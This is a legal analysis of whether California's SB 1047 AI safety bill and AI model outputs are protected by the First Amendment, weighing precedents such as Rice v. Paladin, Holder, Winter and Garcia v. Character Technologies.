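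The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) supports this reply. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, because Congress was worried about China collecting users' data, a concern unrelated to what the videos showed. A law can therefore close an outlet that millions of people use for speech if the reason for closing it is unrelated to what they say.

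The burn ban is too easy a comparison, though, because it applies to every fire, and most fires have nothing to do with speech. SB 1047 applied only to AI models, which the professors themselves call tools for "composing, transmitting, or refining human expression". Courts are suspicious of rules that single out the tools of expression. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, even though there was no sign that Minnesota wanted to censor anyone. California would have answered that it singled out AI models because they pose a danger that paper and ink do not.

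The professors agreed that courts should strike down some AI laws, such as one forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. They also said that SB 1047 itself could have become unconstitutional if California's regulators had rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them, or had purposely set safety standards too high for anyone to meet. In either case, the rule would no longer have fitted its purpose of preventing catastrophes.

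The second example is close to how the bill's fiercest critics described it. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, Andreessen Horowitz claimed developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the listed dangers. The bill's text at the time required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. If the claim had been true, the professors' own reasoning would have counted against the bill.

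The doubt was greater for open-weight models. In a recorded interview, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier asked how the maker of a model like Llama 3.1 could give reasonable assurance that a foreign criminal would not modify it and cause a critical harm. Wiener said he was not a technologist and that testing experts should answer. He added that Meta, which makes Llama, said it was already testing its models. That shows tests existed, but not that an open-weight model could pass them. A challenger would have pressed this point, because a standard that no open-weight model could meet would amount to a ban on releasing model weights openly.

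### What Wiener and the bill's sponsors answered

Wiener's main public replies do not address the First Amendment. On 1 July 2024 he wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups. His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) discusses their claims about prison, lawsuits, companies leaving California and open-source software, but does not mention free speech. Nor does his letter to Lofgren six weeks later. In the interview with Frazier he mentioned the First Amendment once, to say that Andreessen Horowitz had a right to post its complaints on Twitter.

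Legislative staff also didn't discuss the question in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis of the bill or the Assembly privacy committee's June analysis, and the sponsors' statements quoted there don't discuss it either. *Setting the Record Straight*, a later reply by the sponsor Encode Justice to House Democrats who had criticized the bill, defended its approach to testing and open-source developers. The most likely reason for the silence is that the opponents these people were answering had mostly complained about other things.

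Some of Wiener's statements would still have mattered in court. In July he told the investors that developers would not need "permission or a license from the government to train or release a model". In August he told Lofgren that the bill avoided licensing even though Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended it to Congress. The absence of licensing made the bill look less like the export rules in *Bernstein*, but the draft he was defending still required an auditor's certificate before release. The auditor would have been a private firm, so Wiener was right that no government office would issue the permission, but that distinction might not have mattered to a developer waiting for its certificate.

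He also described the Attorney General's power too narrowly. In his July letter, he told the investors that the state could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. According to the Assembly privacy committee, a court could also act on an "imminent risk or threat to public safety" and could order a model's weights deleted. Someone who regards weights as speech would see an order to destroy them before any harm occurs as one of the most severe restraints a court can impose.

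Wiener's letter to Lofgren supports the professors' distinction between function and message, though he probably didn't intend it to. To show that California was not neglecting other dangers, he listed several other AI bills, including AB 2839, which banned deceptively altered election advertising. Newsom signed that bill in September 2024, and within weeks a federal judge blocked most of it under the First Amendment. AB 2839 restricted election material because of what it showed voters, while the professors said SB 1047 did not restrict material because of its message.

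### Amendments that weakened the speech objection

Some amendments made SB 1047 easier to defend against a speech challenge, although the legislature gave other reasons for them. The most useful came in June, when the Assembly privacy committee removed the ban on training a risky model. The complaint that the bill banned the creation of speech had applied most clearly to that rule.

At the same time, the committee narrowed the shutdown duty to reassure open-source developers. A hardware switch would now satisfy it, so the duty became harder to describe as an order to write code.

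In August the legislature removed from the bill the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have accredited auditors and received developers' certifications. Wiener had told Frazier that he was "not wedded" to the office after Anthropic proposed dropping it. The legislature also removed the requirement to submit a certificate before release. The professors had worried that officials would reject certifications unread, and this change removed the most obvious way for that to happen. The change to reasonable care eased their other worry, about standards that no one could meet.

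In June the committee amended the bill to exclude harms that result from information in a model's output if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible". The sponsors and Wiener did not want developers to be held responsible for facts that anyone could find online. The amendment narrowed the bill, which made it easier to defend under any First Amendment test. But it also meant that whether the bill applied could depend on which information a model gave a user, and a challenger could have cited that as proof that the bill regulated content.

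### Whether unreadability proves too much

Salib and colleagues group model weights with machine code, which *Corley* calls object code, and do not generally regard either as human expression. This conflicts with the Second Circuit's position and creates a problem, because most commercial software reaches the public as machine code.

Players buy violent video games like those in *Brown* in a form they cannot read. If California had allowed stores to sell a game's source code on paper but banned the discs, it would plainly have restricted the game. A digital film is also a list of numbers that makes no sense until a machine plays it. Unreadable files can therefore carry protected speech, so the professors need another reason to exclude weights.

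One difference is authorship. When a game disc runs, the player sees scenes that writers and artists made, and the professors themselves cite narrative games as software that conveys something from its creator's mind. A general-purpose model has no script, and nobody at the company decides in advance how it will answer a user's question. This seems to me the best form of the argument, but it shifts the issue from whether people can read weights to whether a model's outputs are anyone's speech.

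Authorship is also a steadier test than readability, which changes as researchers get better at working out what goes on inside models. It would be odd if weights gained constitutional protection each time researchers published a result. What researchers learn is usually something the developer did not know and never meant to convey, so discovering it does not make the weights the developer's speech.

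### Human choices inside the weights

The claim that no human writes weights is most convincing for the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a vast collection of text. Developers then shape its behaviour more deliberately by writing sample answers, paying people to compare responses, and training the model further on the results. Some also publish long statements of how the model should behave. Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its models in 2023, and OpenAI released a first Model Spec in May 2024, a month before the professors' article appeared. These documents are certainly speech, and their writers want to influence what the model tells people about politics, medicine and other subjects.

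A developer could argue that its weights implement these editorial decisions. It would cite *Moody*, in which most of the justices agreed that a social media company expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show. Dolphin would be a good example, since changing Qwen's account of the camps in Xinjiang looks like editing.

This weakens the professors' first claim more than their second. If weights carry some human expression, a law about weights may affect speech, and a court would have to take the First Amendment seriously. But SB 1047 would have applied in the same way regardless of what a model said about Xinjiang or which values its developer preferred.

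The safeguard duty came closest to interfering with developers' editorial choices. One common way to stop a model from helping with a weapon is to train it to refuse, and refusals are part of the behaviour that developers shape most deliberately. If a developer met the duty this way, the state would have been requiring a particular editorial choice, although a very narrow one that few developers would object to. But the bill also let developers choose other safeguards, such as filters or limits on who could use the model.

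### Whether the bill was content-neutral

The professors' second claim holds only if SB 1047 is content-neutral, which depends partly on the critical harms the bill lists. Some involve a model acting by itself, for example by doing something that would be a serious felony if a person did it. Others involve a model helping someone else, and much of the help with a biological weapon could consist of explaining what to do.

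*Vartuli* and *Corley* fit the first kind of harm well. Vartuli's customers were supposed to act without thinking, and DeCSS unlocked films whether or not anyone read the code. A model that breaks into a power company's computers is also doing something rather than informing anyone. But a person who asks a model how to grow a pathogen must read the answer, understand it and decide to act on it. If the state forbids releasing a model because it can give that answer, the danger the state is trying to prevent comes from what the answer says.

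California would have replied that SB 1047 regulated models' capabilities. State officials would not have reviewed a model's answers to decide whether they approved of them, and a model could have failed the test for dangerous capabilities before it had explained anything to anyone. But the test would have worked by asking the model for dangerous information and checking whether it gave any.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the biggest obstacle to that reply. An American human rights group wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish organisation on the government's list of terrorist groups, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. Federal law makes it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training and expert advice. The government argued that *O'Brien* should apply because the law regulated conduct. The Supreme Court refused to apply it because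 whether the group could speak to the PKK depended on what it wanted to say. The law covered teaching a specific skill but not passing on general knowledge. SB 1047's exemption for publicly accessible information drew a rather similar line.

The Court still upheld the ban, by six votes to three, under a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny. Salib and colleagues list help for foreign terrorists among the kinds of dangerous speech that the state may restrict, and they thought the capabilities in SB 1047 would almost certainly fall into one of these categories. But *Holder* concerned people working with named terrorist groups, and the justices gave considerable weight to the views of Congress and the executive branch on terrorism and foreign affairs. A state legislature would get less deference, and a developer that posts weights for everyone is not working with any particular group.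 California might therefore have had to defend the bill's rules on weapons advice under strict scrutiny, even if a court reviewed its rules on cyberattacks more leniently.

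## Whether a model's outputs are protected speech

SB 1047's restrictions on weapons advice would have faced strict scrutiny only if a model's answers count as the speech of a person or company. In that case, a duty to stop a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen would restrict what someone may say. Otherwise, it would regulate how a product behaves, much like a requirement to fit a guard on a saw.

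A frontier safety law can hardly avoid the question of whether a model's outputs are protected speech, for reasons set out in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024). Legislators can't require safe weights, because nobody knows how to recognise them, and no choice of training data guarantees a safe model. A state therefore has to let developers train their models, then examine the outputs and attach legal consequences to them. SB 1047 took roughly this approach. Salib, one of the three professors who defended the bill in Lawfare, was also an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated Action Fund sponsored it.

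*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023), the main article on the other side, agrees with Salib that an AI model has no constitutional rights. Any protection has to come from the rights of the developer who trained the model, the user who prompts it, or whoever reads the answer.

### The developer as speaker

Volokh and colleagues compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher and see no reason for the law to treat the two differently. A publisher need not write the articles, but it hires the reporters and sets the rules they work by. An AI company likewise chooses which sources to train on and uses human feedback to steer the model's output.

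A year later, the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, on the Florida and Texas moderation laws, gave this argument its best precedent. The majority reasoned that a social media company creates an expressive product when it arranges other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not change the mix of posts to make public debate more balanced. Because the Court sent both cases back for other reasons, three justices dismissed this discussion as non-binding. A developer could cite *Moody* to argue that its model's answers are protected, as well as its weights. xAI has since claimed that a Colorado law would alter its model's outputs.

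Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that since the 1970s the Court has been moving from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editorial control, which favors developers. Mei concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, but also fears that free speech law is turning into "a generalized veto on governance itself".

*Moody* leaves room for doubt about whether chatbot outputs are protected, though. The majority did not consider feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a concurrence whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine which posts qualify. A chatbot's developer is even less directly involved in any particular answer, because the answer does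 not exist until a user asks for it.

Salib would answer no to Barrett's question. Unlike a video game designer, a company building a general-purpose model wants it to be able to say almost anything. ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers probably have no views. Salib thinks training a model to be polite or cautious doesn't make its outputs the company's speech. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", we wouldn't conclude that the mother is fond of Jennifer.

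Salib wrote before the Court decided *Moody*, but he had already answered the platforms' argument. He argues that a company adopts a model's words as its own when it reads the answer and decides to publish it, whereas a safety law applies earlier, when the model generates the answer. A state could forbid the release of a model that designs a new chemical weapon and still let the company post the design on its website. Salib compares this to punishing an official for leaking a secret, which the government can do without regulating the newspaper that would have printed it.

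Volokh and colleagues concede that their argument may prove too much, because a company's hiring and budget decisions also affect what it says, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of those decisions. They also concede that employees have neither written nor seen most of what a model produces. They find the argument more convincing when a few people carefully train a model to reflect their own opinions. They call the question hard and suggest that users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer.

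A developer's claim that its model's outputs are its own message is especially awkward in a case about weapons instructions, because large AI companies train their models to refuse requests for them. The company would be telling a judge that its message was an answer it had tried to prevent.

### The user as speaker

People also use models to produce their own writing. Volokh and colleagues compare this to filming the police. Several federal appeals courts protect a person's right to record officers in public, even though recording isn't speaking, because the footage lets the person say something later. Volokh and colleagues would give AI tools the same full protection as the internet. Mark and Scher (2025) want the government to restrict the release of dangerous models, but in *Governing AI R&D* they also think the First Amendment probably protects what people use a model to create.

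Salib argues that text a person requests becomes their speech only when they adopt it as their own. If Amber asks Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, Betty is the author, and the poem becomes Amber's speech only if Amber recites it. He thinks the same is true of a person who asks ChatGPT for the haiku. That seems right for a one-line request, but less so for a writer who pastes in a finished essay and asks for corrections. Salib accepts that a model can be a tool for speech in such cases, and he would apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that limit it.

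For that test to apply to a rule about dangerous answers, Salib has to explain why the rule isn't content-based. He relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld a zoning rule that kept adult cinemas away from homes, schools and churches. The rule depended on what the cinemas showed, but the Court accepted that the city was worried about crime and other effects on the neighbourhood. Salib argues that a state worried about mass death is in the same position, because it doesn't object to anyone's ideas about bioterrorism.

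*Reno*, the online indecency case, is a problem for this argument. The government relied on *Renton* in that case too, but the Court rejected the comparison because Congress was trying to protect children from the material's direct effect on them. Weapons advice does harm only through a reader, so it is closer to the material in *Reno*. *Renton* better suits a model that carries out an attack by itself.

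### The reader's right to receive information

Volokh and colleagues rely mainly on the rights of readers. The First Amendment protects "speech" without specifying whose, and they argue that people need to hear ideas from any source in order to vote, think and look for the truth. Americans have a right to read Machiavelli, for example, even though he has no constitutional rights himself. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that required the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, not the foreign sender's.

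Volokh and colleagues think the value of the words to the reader can support full protection even without a protected speaker. Salib agrees that listeners have rights, but thinks those rights provide much weaker protection when the speaker has none.

Salib's main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The government had refused to let Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, enter the country to speak at Stanford and elsewhere. Mandel had no First Amendment rights as a foreigner abroad, so the Court considered the rights of the American professors who wanted to hear him. They lost because the government had given a "legitimate and bona fide" reason for keeping him out. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California stop journalists from choosing particular prisoners to interview.

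The two cases arose at the border and in prison, where the government has unusual power. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to *Kleindienst*, and Salib answers with another immigration case, *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945). There the government failed to deport a foreign union organiser, who had speech rights of his own because he already lived in the United States. *Bridges* shows that the speaker's status matters, but not that listeners would do as badly outside immigration and prisons, and in *Lamont* they won. Salib explains *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, but the Court wrote of the addressee's right to receive mail.

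*Kleindienst* also gives the state more power than Salib seems to want. The law that kept Mandel out targeted people who advocated communism, but the Court upheld it. Under the same test, a state might defend a ban on AI criticism of the government if it had a plausible reason that was not a pretext. Salib and colleagues agreed in their Lawfare article that courts should strike down such a ban.

Volokh and colleagues have the better argument when the output is political speech. Their examples are laws against AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion, gender identity or climate change. It is less clear that readers have as strong an interest in working instructions for a nerve agent.

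### What the judge held in Garcia

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was one of the first judges to face the question, in a wrongful death suit rather than a challenge to a safety law. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. In October 2024 she sued the app's maker, the maker's two founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project describe the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

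The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. They compared the app's characters to computer-controlled characters in a video game, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway rejected that argument on 21 May 2025. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", a line that TechFreedom quotes with disbelief in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026).

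Akin's title makes the ruling sound broader than it was. At that stage, a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks only whether they could support a claim. According to a Free Speech Center news report, Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She left that question open, and the company could raise it again once there was evidence.

She also ruled that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots produce. The two rulings are hard to reconcile, because if the output isn't speech, it is unclear what users have a right to receive. In the second ruling, she adopted the basic idea of Volokh and colleagues but did not say how much protection it gives.

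Free speech groups wanted a higher court to consider the question quickly. A defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so in June 2025 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) offered the court its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which urged the court to allow one. On its website, FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she was wrong. Scholars had not settled the question by April 2026 either. Aswad's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026) describes a lively debate over whether users' rights protect AI outputs at all.

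A developer trying to block SB 1047 before it took effect would have needed a preliminary injunction, which would have required showing that it was likely to win. A judge who, like Conway, was not yet prepared to call outputs speech would probably have refused to grant one.

### What each answer would mean for SB 1047

On Salib's account of listeners' rights, SB 1047 would easily have survived a First Amendment challenge, because preventing mass casualties is plainly a legitimate reason to regulate. A state could have gone further and added a margin of safety. For example, Salib suggests legal consequences if a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison. Users quickly find ways around safeguards, so a model that provides those recipes in testing might provide one for the nerve agent VX after release.

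If a court treated outputs as tools for speech, the state would have to write narrower rules. Salib says it should restrict only answers that give real help in making especially dangerous compounds, not answers about chemistry in general. SB 1047 would probably have met that standard too, since it applied only to critical harms.

AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains that if a chatbot's output is fully protected, a law regulating its message would face strict scrutiny unless the output fell into a narrow exception such as incitement or true threats. The incitement exception fits badly because the state must show that the speaker meant to cause lawless action and that the action was imminent. A developer that tried to prevent an answer did not intend it, and SB 1047 was meant to work long before any attack was imminent.

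California could have shown a compelling interest under strict scrutiny, so the dispute would have been about whether the law was narrowly tailored. Salib thinks a ban on only the most dangerous outputs might survive, but one that included his margin of safety might not. He cites *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), in which the Supreme Court kept a law against online pornography on hold because filtering software might protect children while restricting less speech.

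SB 1047 was narrower than the law Salib had in mind. It set no penalty for a recipe for rat poison, excluded publicly accessible information, and let developers choose their own safeguards. The ban on release would have been the hardest part to defend, because it would have kept all of a model's harmless answers from the public to stop a few dangerous ones. For a closed model, California could have argued that the developer only had to filter out the dangerous answers and could release the rest. It could not have argued this for an open-weight model, because users can remove the filters.

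The developer of an open-weight model would have had trouble claiming the answers as its own speech, though, because it does not control what altered copies produce, and would have had to rely on the rights of the people who use the model. Conway's ruling that a company may assert its users' rights would have helped, even though she was not prepared to call the output speech.

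## Liability for help with weapons under SB 1047

Even if a court had ruled that a model's answers are protected speech, California could have argued that speech loses much of its protection when it helps someone commit a crime. Courts have allowed prosecutions or lawsuits over instructions for making drugs, cheating on taxes and committing murder. In most of those cases, the speaker meant to help criminals or knew they were doing so. A developer could have violated SB 1047 without that intent or knowledge, just by failing to take reasonable care.

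### What counted as a critical harm

The enrolled bill of the California Legislature defined a critical harm as any of four kinds of harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or a derivative of one:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it;
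- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill defined neither "mass casualties" nor "materially enabled". A court would probably have read "materially" to exclude trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a weapon-maker's notes, but it would have had less guidance on whether the word covered a model that saved a competent chemist two weeks of work. Advice about a cyberattack counted only if it amounted to precise instructions, but the weapons clause had no such limit, so a useful hint might have counted.

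Three exclusions narrowed the definition. The most important applied to harm from information that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from a source other than a covered model. The second applied to harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the danger. The third applied to harm that did not result from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model.

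### When the Attorney General could sue

The bill let the Attorney General sue over any violation and ask a court for an order before anyone was hurt. Civil penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat, but the harm could be far smaller than a critical harm. For example, the state could seek a penalty if one person died because a developer neglected its safeguards.

A developer that took reasonable care and released a model that posed no unreasonable risk would have complied with SB 1047 even if someone later used the model in an attack. A catastrophe alone would therefore not have made the developer liable under the bill.

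The state could have recovered punitive damages under an existing section of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, so the developer's state of mind would have mattered for those damages. Victims could not have sued under the bill itself, but it left other laws in place, so they could still have brought ordinary negligence claims. The bill would also have voided contract terms meant to shift a developer's liability to its customers.

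A lawsuit over weapons advice would have raised a free speech question because the harm would have come from someone reading the model's answer and acting on it. The case would have depended on the content of that answer. To prove that the model materially enabled an attack, the Attorney General would have had to show what the model told the user, that the advice worked, and that an ordinary person could not reasonably have found it elsewhere.

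### Advocating a crime and teaching one

A developer would have started with *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television crew to film a rally where he warned that the Klan might take revenge if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence for political ends. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

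SB 1047 could not have met *Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement, but a model that explains how to make a weapon isn't urging anyone to use it. California would have argued that *Brandenburg* protects people who argue for lawbreaking, and that this protection doesn't extend to teaching someone the technique.

The leading case for that argument arose from three murders in Maryland in March 1993. James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Horn's former husband, who wanted the $2 million Trevor had received in a legal settlement, had hired Perry. Perry had followed many of the instructions in a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Enterprises. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

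Paladin wanted a ruling on the First Amendment alone, so it conceded almost everything else for that stage of the case. It agreed that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders for hire, and that it had helped Perry. The trial judge ruled for Paladin because the book did not incite anyone to imminent violence.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel reversed that decision. Judge Luttig wrote for the panel that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed training in how to kill. He relied on *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order against union picketing meant to force an ice company into an illegal business arrangement. Under that decision, speech that is an integral part of a crime is not immune merely because it is speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal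 in 1998, which left the Fourth Circuit's ruling in place, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. Paladin settled the following year, so no jury decided the case.

*Rice* would not have bound a court in California, but Luttig drew on Ninth Circuit cases that would have. In *United States v. Barnett* (1982), the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not automatically protect a man who sold instructions by mail for making illegal drugs. In *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), it upheld convictions over a computer program that helped bookmakers record and analyse illegal bets, finding the program too closely tied to the crime for First Amendment protection. *Mendelsohn* is especially useful to California because it concerned software.

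All of these defendants faced charges or claims of aiding a crime, and Paladin had admitted that it wanted to do so. Luttig saw that his reasoning might threaten publishers who had no such purpose, so he warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. He had in mind publishers with large, mixed audiences, and the developer of a popular chatbot also has such an audience.

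The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) supports his caution. The Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration, but only after reading it as limited to people who purposely solicit or help with specific illegal acts. Nobody thought the developers covered by SB 1047 wanted their customers to build weapons.

### Cases in which knowledge was enough

After the bombings of the 1990s, Congress asked the US Department of Justice (1997) to study bomb-making information in print and online. In the passages that Luttig quotes, the department advised that the government could punish someone who publishes dangerous instructions out of a desire to help criminals.

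Congress took that approach in 1999, when it enacted section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the law bans people from teaching or distributing information on how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if they intend someone to use it in a federal crime of violence, or know that the particular recipient intends to do so. First Amendment concerns helped delay the law over three Congresses, the agency adds.

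Section 842(p) is limited by the teacher's state of mind, and SB 1047 by how accessible the information was. Congress targeted state of mind because the Justice Department had found that bomb manuals were easy to get, so a ban on the information itself would have achieved little. Section 842(p) can therefore apply to a page photocopied from a library book. SB 1047 exempted such a page but covered less accessible information even if the developer had no idea who was asking for it.

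The ban on material support for terrorist groups at issue in the US Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) required less than intent. The plaintiffs hoped to help the Kurdish PKK and the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, become more effective political advocates, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. The plaintiffs plainly did not want to promote violence. They still lost, because the Court refused to read the law as requiring intent to further a group's illegal acts, as JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds law criminalizing material support for terror organizations* (2010) reports.

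*Holder* shows that a state need not always prove a bad purpose. But a defendant still had to know that the group it was helping was a designated terrorist organization or engaged in terrorism. The Court also stressed that people remained free to speak independently about such groups. A developer that releases a model to everyone usually knows only that some of its users may be dangerous.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) comes closest to SB 1047's standard. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had pieced it together from unclassified material and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which bars people from revealing restricted nuclear data if they have "reason to believe" that doing so will harm the United States or help a foreign country.

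Judge Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, blocked publication while the case continued. He accepted that the article did not give building instructions, but found that it contained important ideas that were not public and could help a country get the bomb sooner. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper in Madison printed much of the same information. *The Progressive* then published the article.

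A "reason to believe" standard is much closer to reasonable care than to intent, and Warren applied it to a prior restraint, the type of order courts distrust most. California could have cited his ruling to show that courts relax the rules when the danger is a weapon of mass destruction. But the ruling was a preliminary one by a single trial judge, and no appeals court reviewed it. Warren was also weighing one article that he could read, while a judge assessing a model would have had to consider every answer it might give.

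### Whether carelessness is enough

The main precedent against liability for carelessness is a lawsuit over a mushroom guide. In 1988, two people relied on descriptions in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* while mushroom hunting, ate poisonous mushrooms, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had not written or edited the text.

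Judge Sneed, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), ruled for the publisher. He refused to apply strict liability, which holds the makers of defective products responsible even if they were careful, because it could discourage people from sharing ideas. He also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate. Other courts had reached similar results, including in a suit by a nursing student injured after following a remedy in a textbook.

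A developer could argue that it should have no duty to keep users from poisoning others if a publisher has no duty to keep readers from poisoning themselves. But Sneed distinguished the book from an aeronautical chart, which several courts had treated as a product. He compared a chart to a compass and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. If a developer trains its model to refuse weapons requests and the model answers one, the model has arguably failed in this way. The developer would reply that the answer is still information, like the advice in the mushroom book.

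*Winter* also differs because Putnam had only distributed the book, while a developer builds and tests its own model. The decision applied California tort law, with the First Amendment as a guide, but a legislature can create duties that the common law lacks. SB 1047 would have created such a duty, so only the constitutional part of the argument would have remained.

California had its own negligence case, *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station offered prizes to teenagers who found a travelling disc jockey and kept broadcasting his location. Two teenagers racing to reach him caused a fatal crash. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station even though the drivers had acted on words they heard on the radio. Sneed thought the case had nothing to do with publishing, because the station had organised a competitive chase.

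Libel law also gives the state some support, because it shows that the First Amendment does not always require proof of intent or recklessness before a speaker is liable. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let private citizens recover for damaging falsehoods by proving negligence. But *Gertz* concerned false statements of fact, which have little value in themselves, unlike an accurate explanation of chemistry.

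Courts usually require a guilty state of mind because careful speakers would otherwise hold back lawful speech. A developer worried about a negligence suit might train its model to refuse a medical student's questions about toxins. SB 1047 reduced that risk by setting a very high threshold of harm and requiring only reasonable care, a standard that lets a court consider how many useful answers a safeguard would block. Under *Rice* alone, that might not have been enough. California's better argument would have been that it was setting safety standards for a system that a developer could test and filter before release, rather than holding an author liable for a sentence.

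### A textbook, a tutor and an agent

The strength of that argument depends on what the model does. Suppose first that a person who wants to make a biological weapon asks a covered model how a disease spreads, and the model repeats a passage from a standard textbook. Someone later uses the information in an attack that kills many people.

The public-information exclusion would probably have protected the developer, since anyone can buy the textbook or read it in a library. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exclusion was narrower than many people assumed, because some public information is not accessible to an "ordinary person". The exclusion might not have covered a paper in an obscure journal, for example. The bill also left unclear whether information counts as accessible if an ordinary person can obtain it but not understand it. SB 53 replaced the "ordinary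 person" test with one that asked whether the information was public "in a substantially similar form", according to a 2025 summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The precedents favour the developer too. The developer has not urged anyone to act, so the state cannot rely on *Brandenburg*. It also has neither the purpose that Paladin admitted nor the knowledge that section 842(p) requires. *Winter* suggests that passing on a book's contents creates no duty of care. A human teacher who read out the same passage to help a terrorist could go to prison, but the teacher's liability would rest on that purpose.

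In the second version, the person has tried to make the weapon and failed. They describe what happened, and the model identifies the mistake and suggests a correction. Every fact it uses may appear in some textbook, so the developer would say the exclusion applies. California would answer that no textbook contains a diagnosis of this person's failure. California's reading seems better, because the model supplied expertise the person lacked. It is also much easier to argue that this help materially enabled the attack.

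*Rice* and *Holder* support the state more strongly when a model answers follow-up questions. In *Rice*, Judge Luttig described instructions so detailed that it was as if the teacher were present at the crime, and such a model fits that description better than a printed manual does. *Holder* distinguished training in a specific skill from general knowledge, and troubleshooting is training in a specific skill. If a human expert had given the same advice after learning what it was for, section 842(p) would probably apply.

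The developer, though, was not part of the conversation. It may have known from testing that its model could give such help, but not that this user would ask for it. Luttig thought such general knowledge of possible misuse might not be enough. The state's case would be stronger if the developer's monitoring had flagged the conversation and the developer had let it continue, because it would then have known about a particular user. If the developer had published the model's weights, it could not have monitored the conversation, so the case against it would have rested entirely on the care it took before release.

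In the third version, the person gives the model a goal and lets it act as an agent, using other software to carry out a series of steps. The model orders supplies and operates laboratory equipment, and the person learns nothing about how the weapon works. The weapons clause would cover this. The clause on autonomous conduct might too, if the person exercised little oversight. The test under that clause is whether the same conduct would be a crime if a human committed it, so the model's inability to form criminal intent would not matter.

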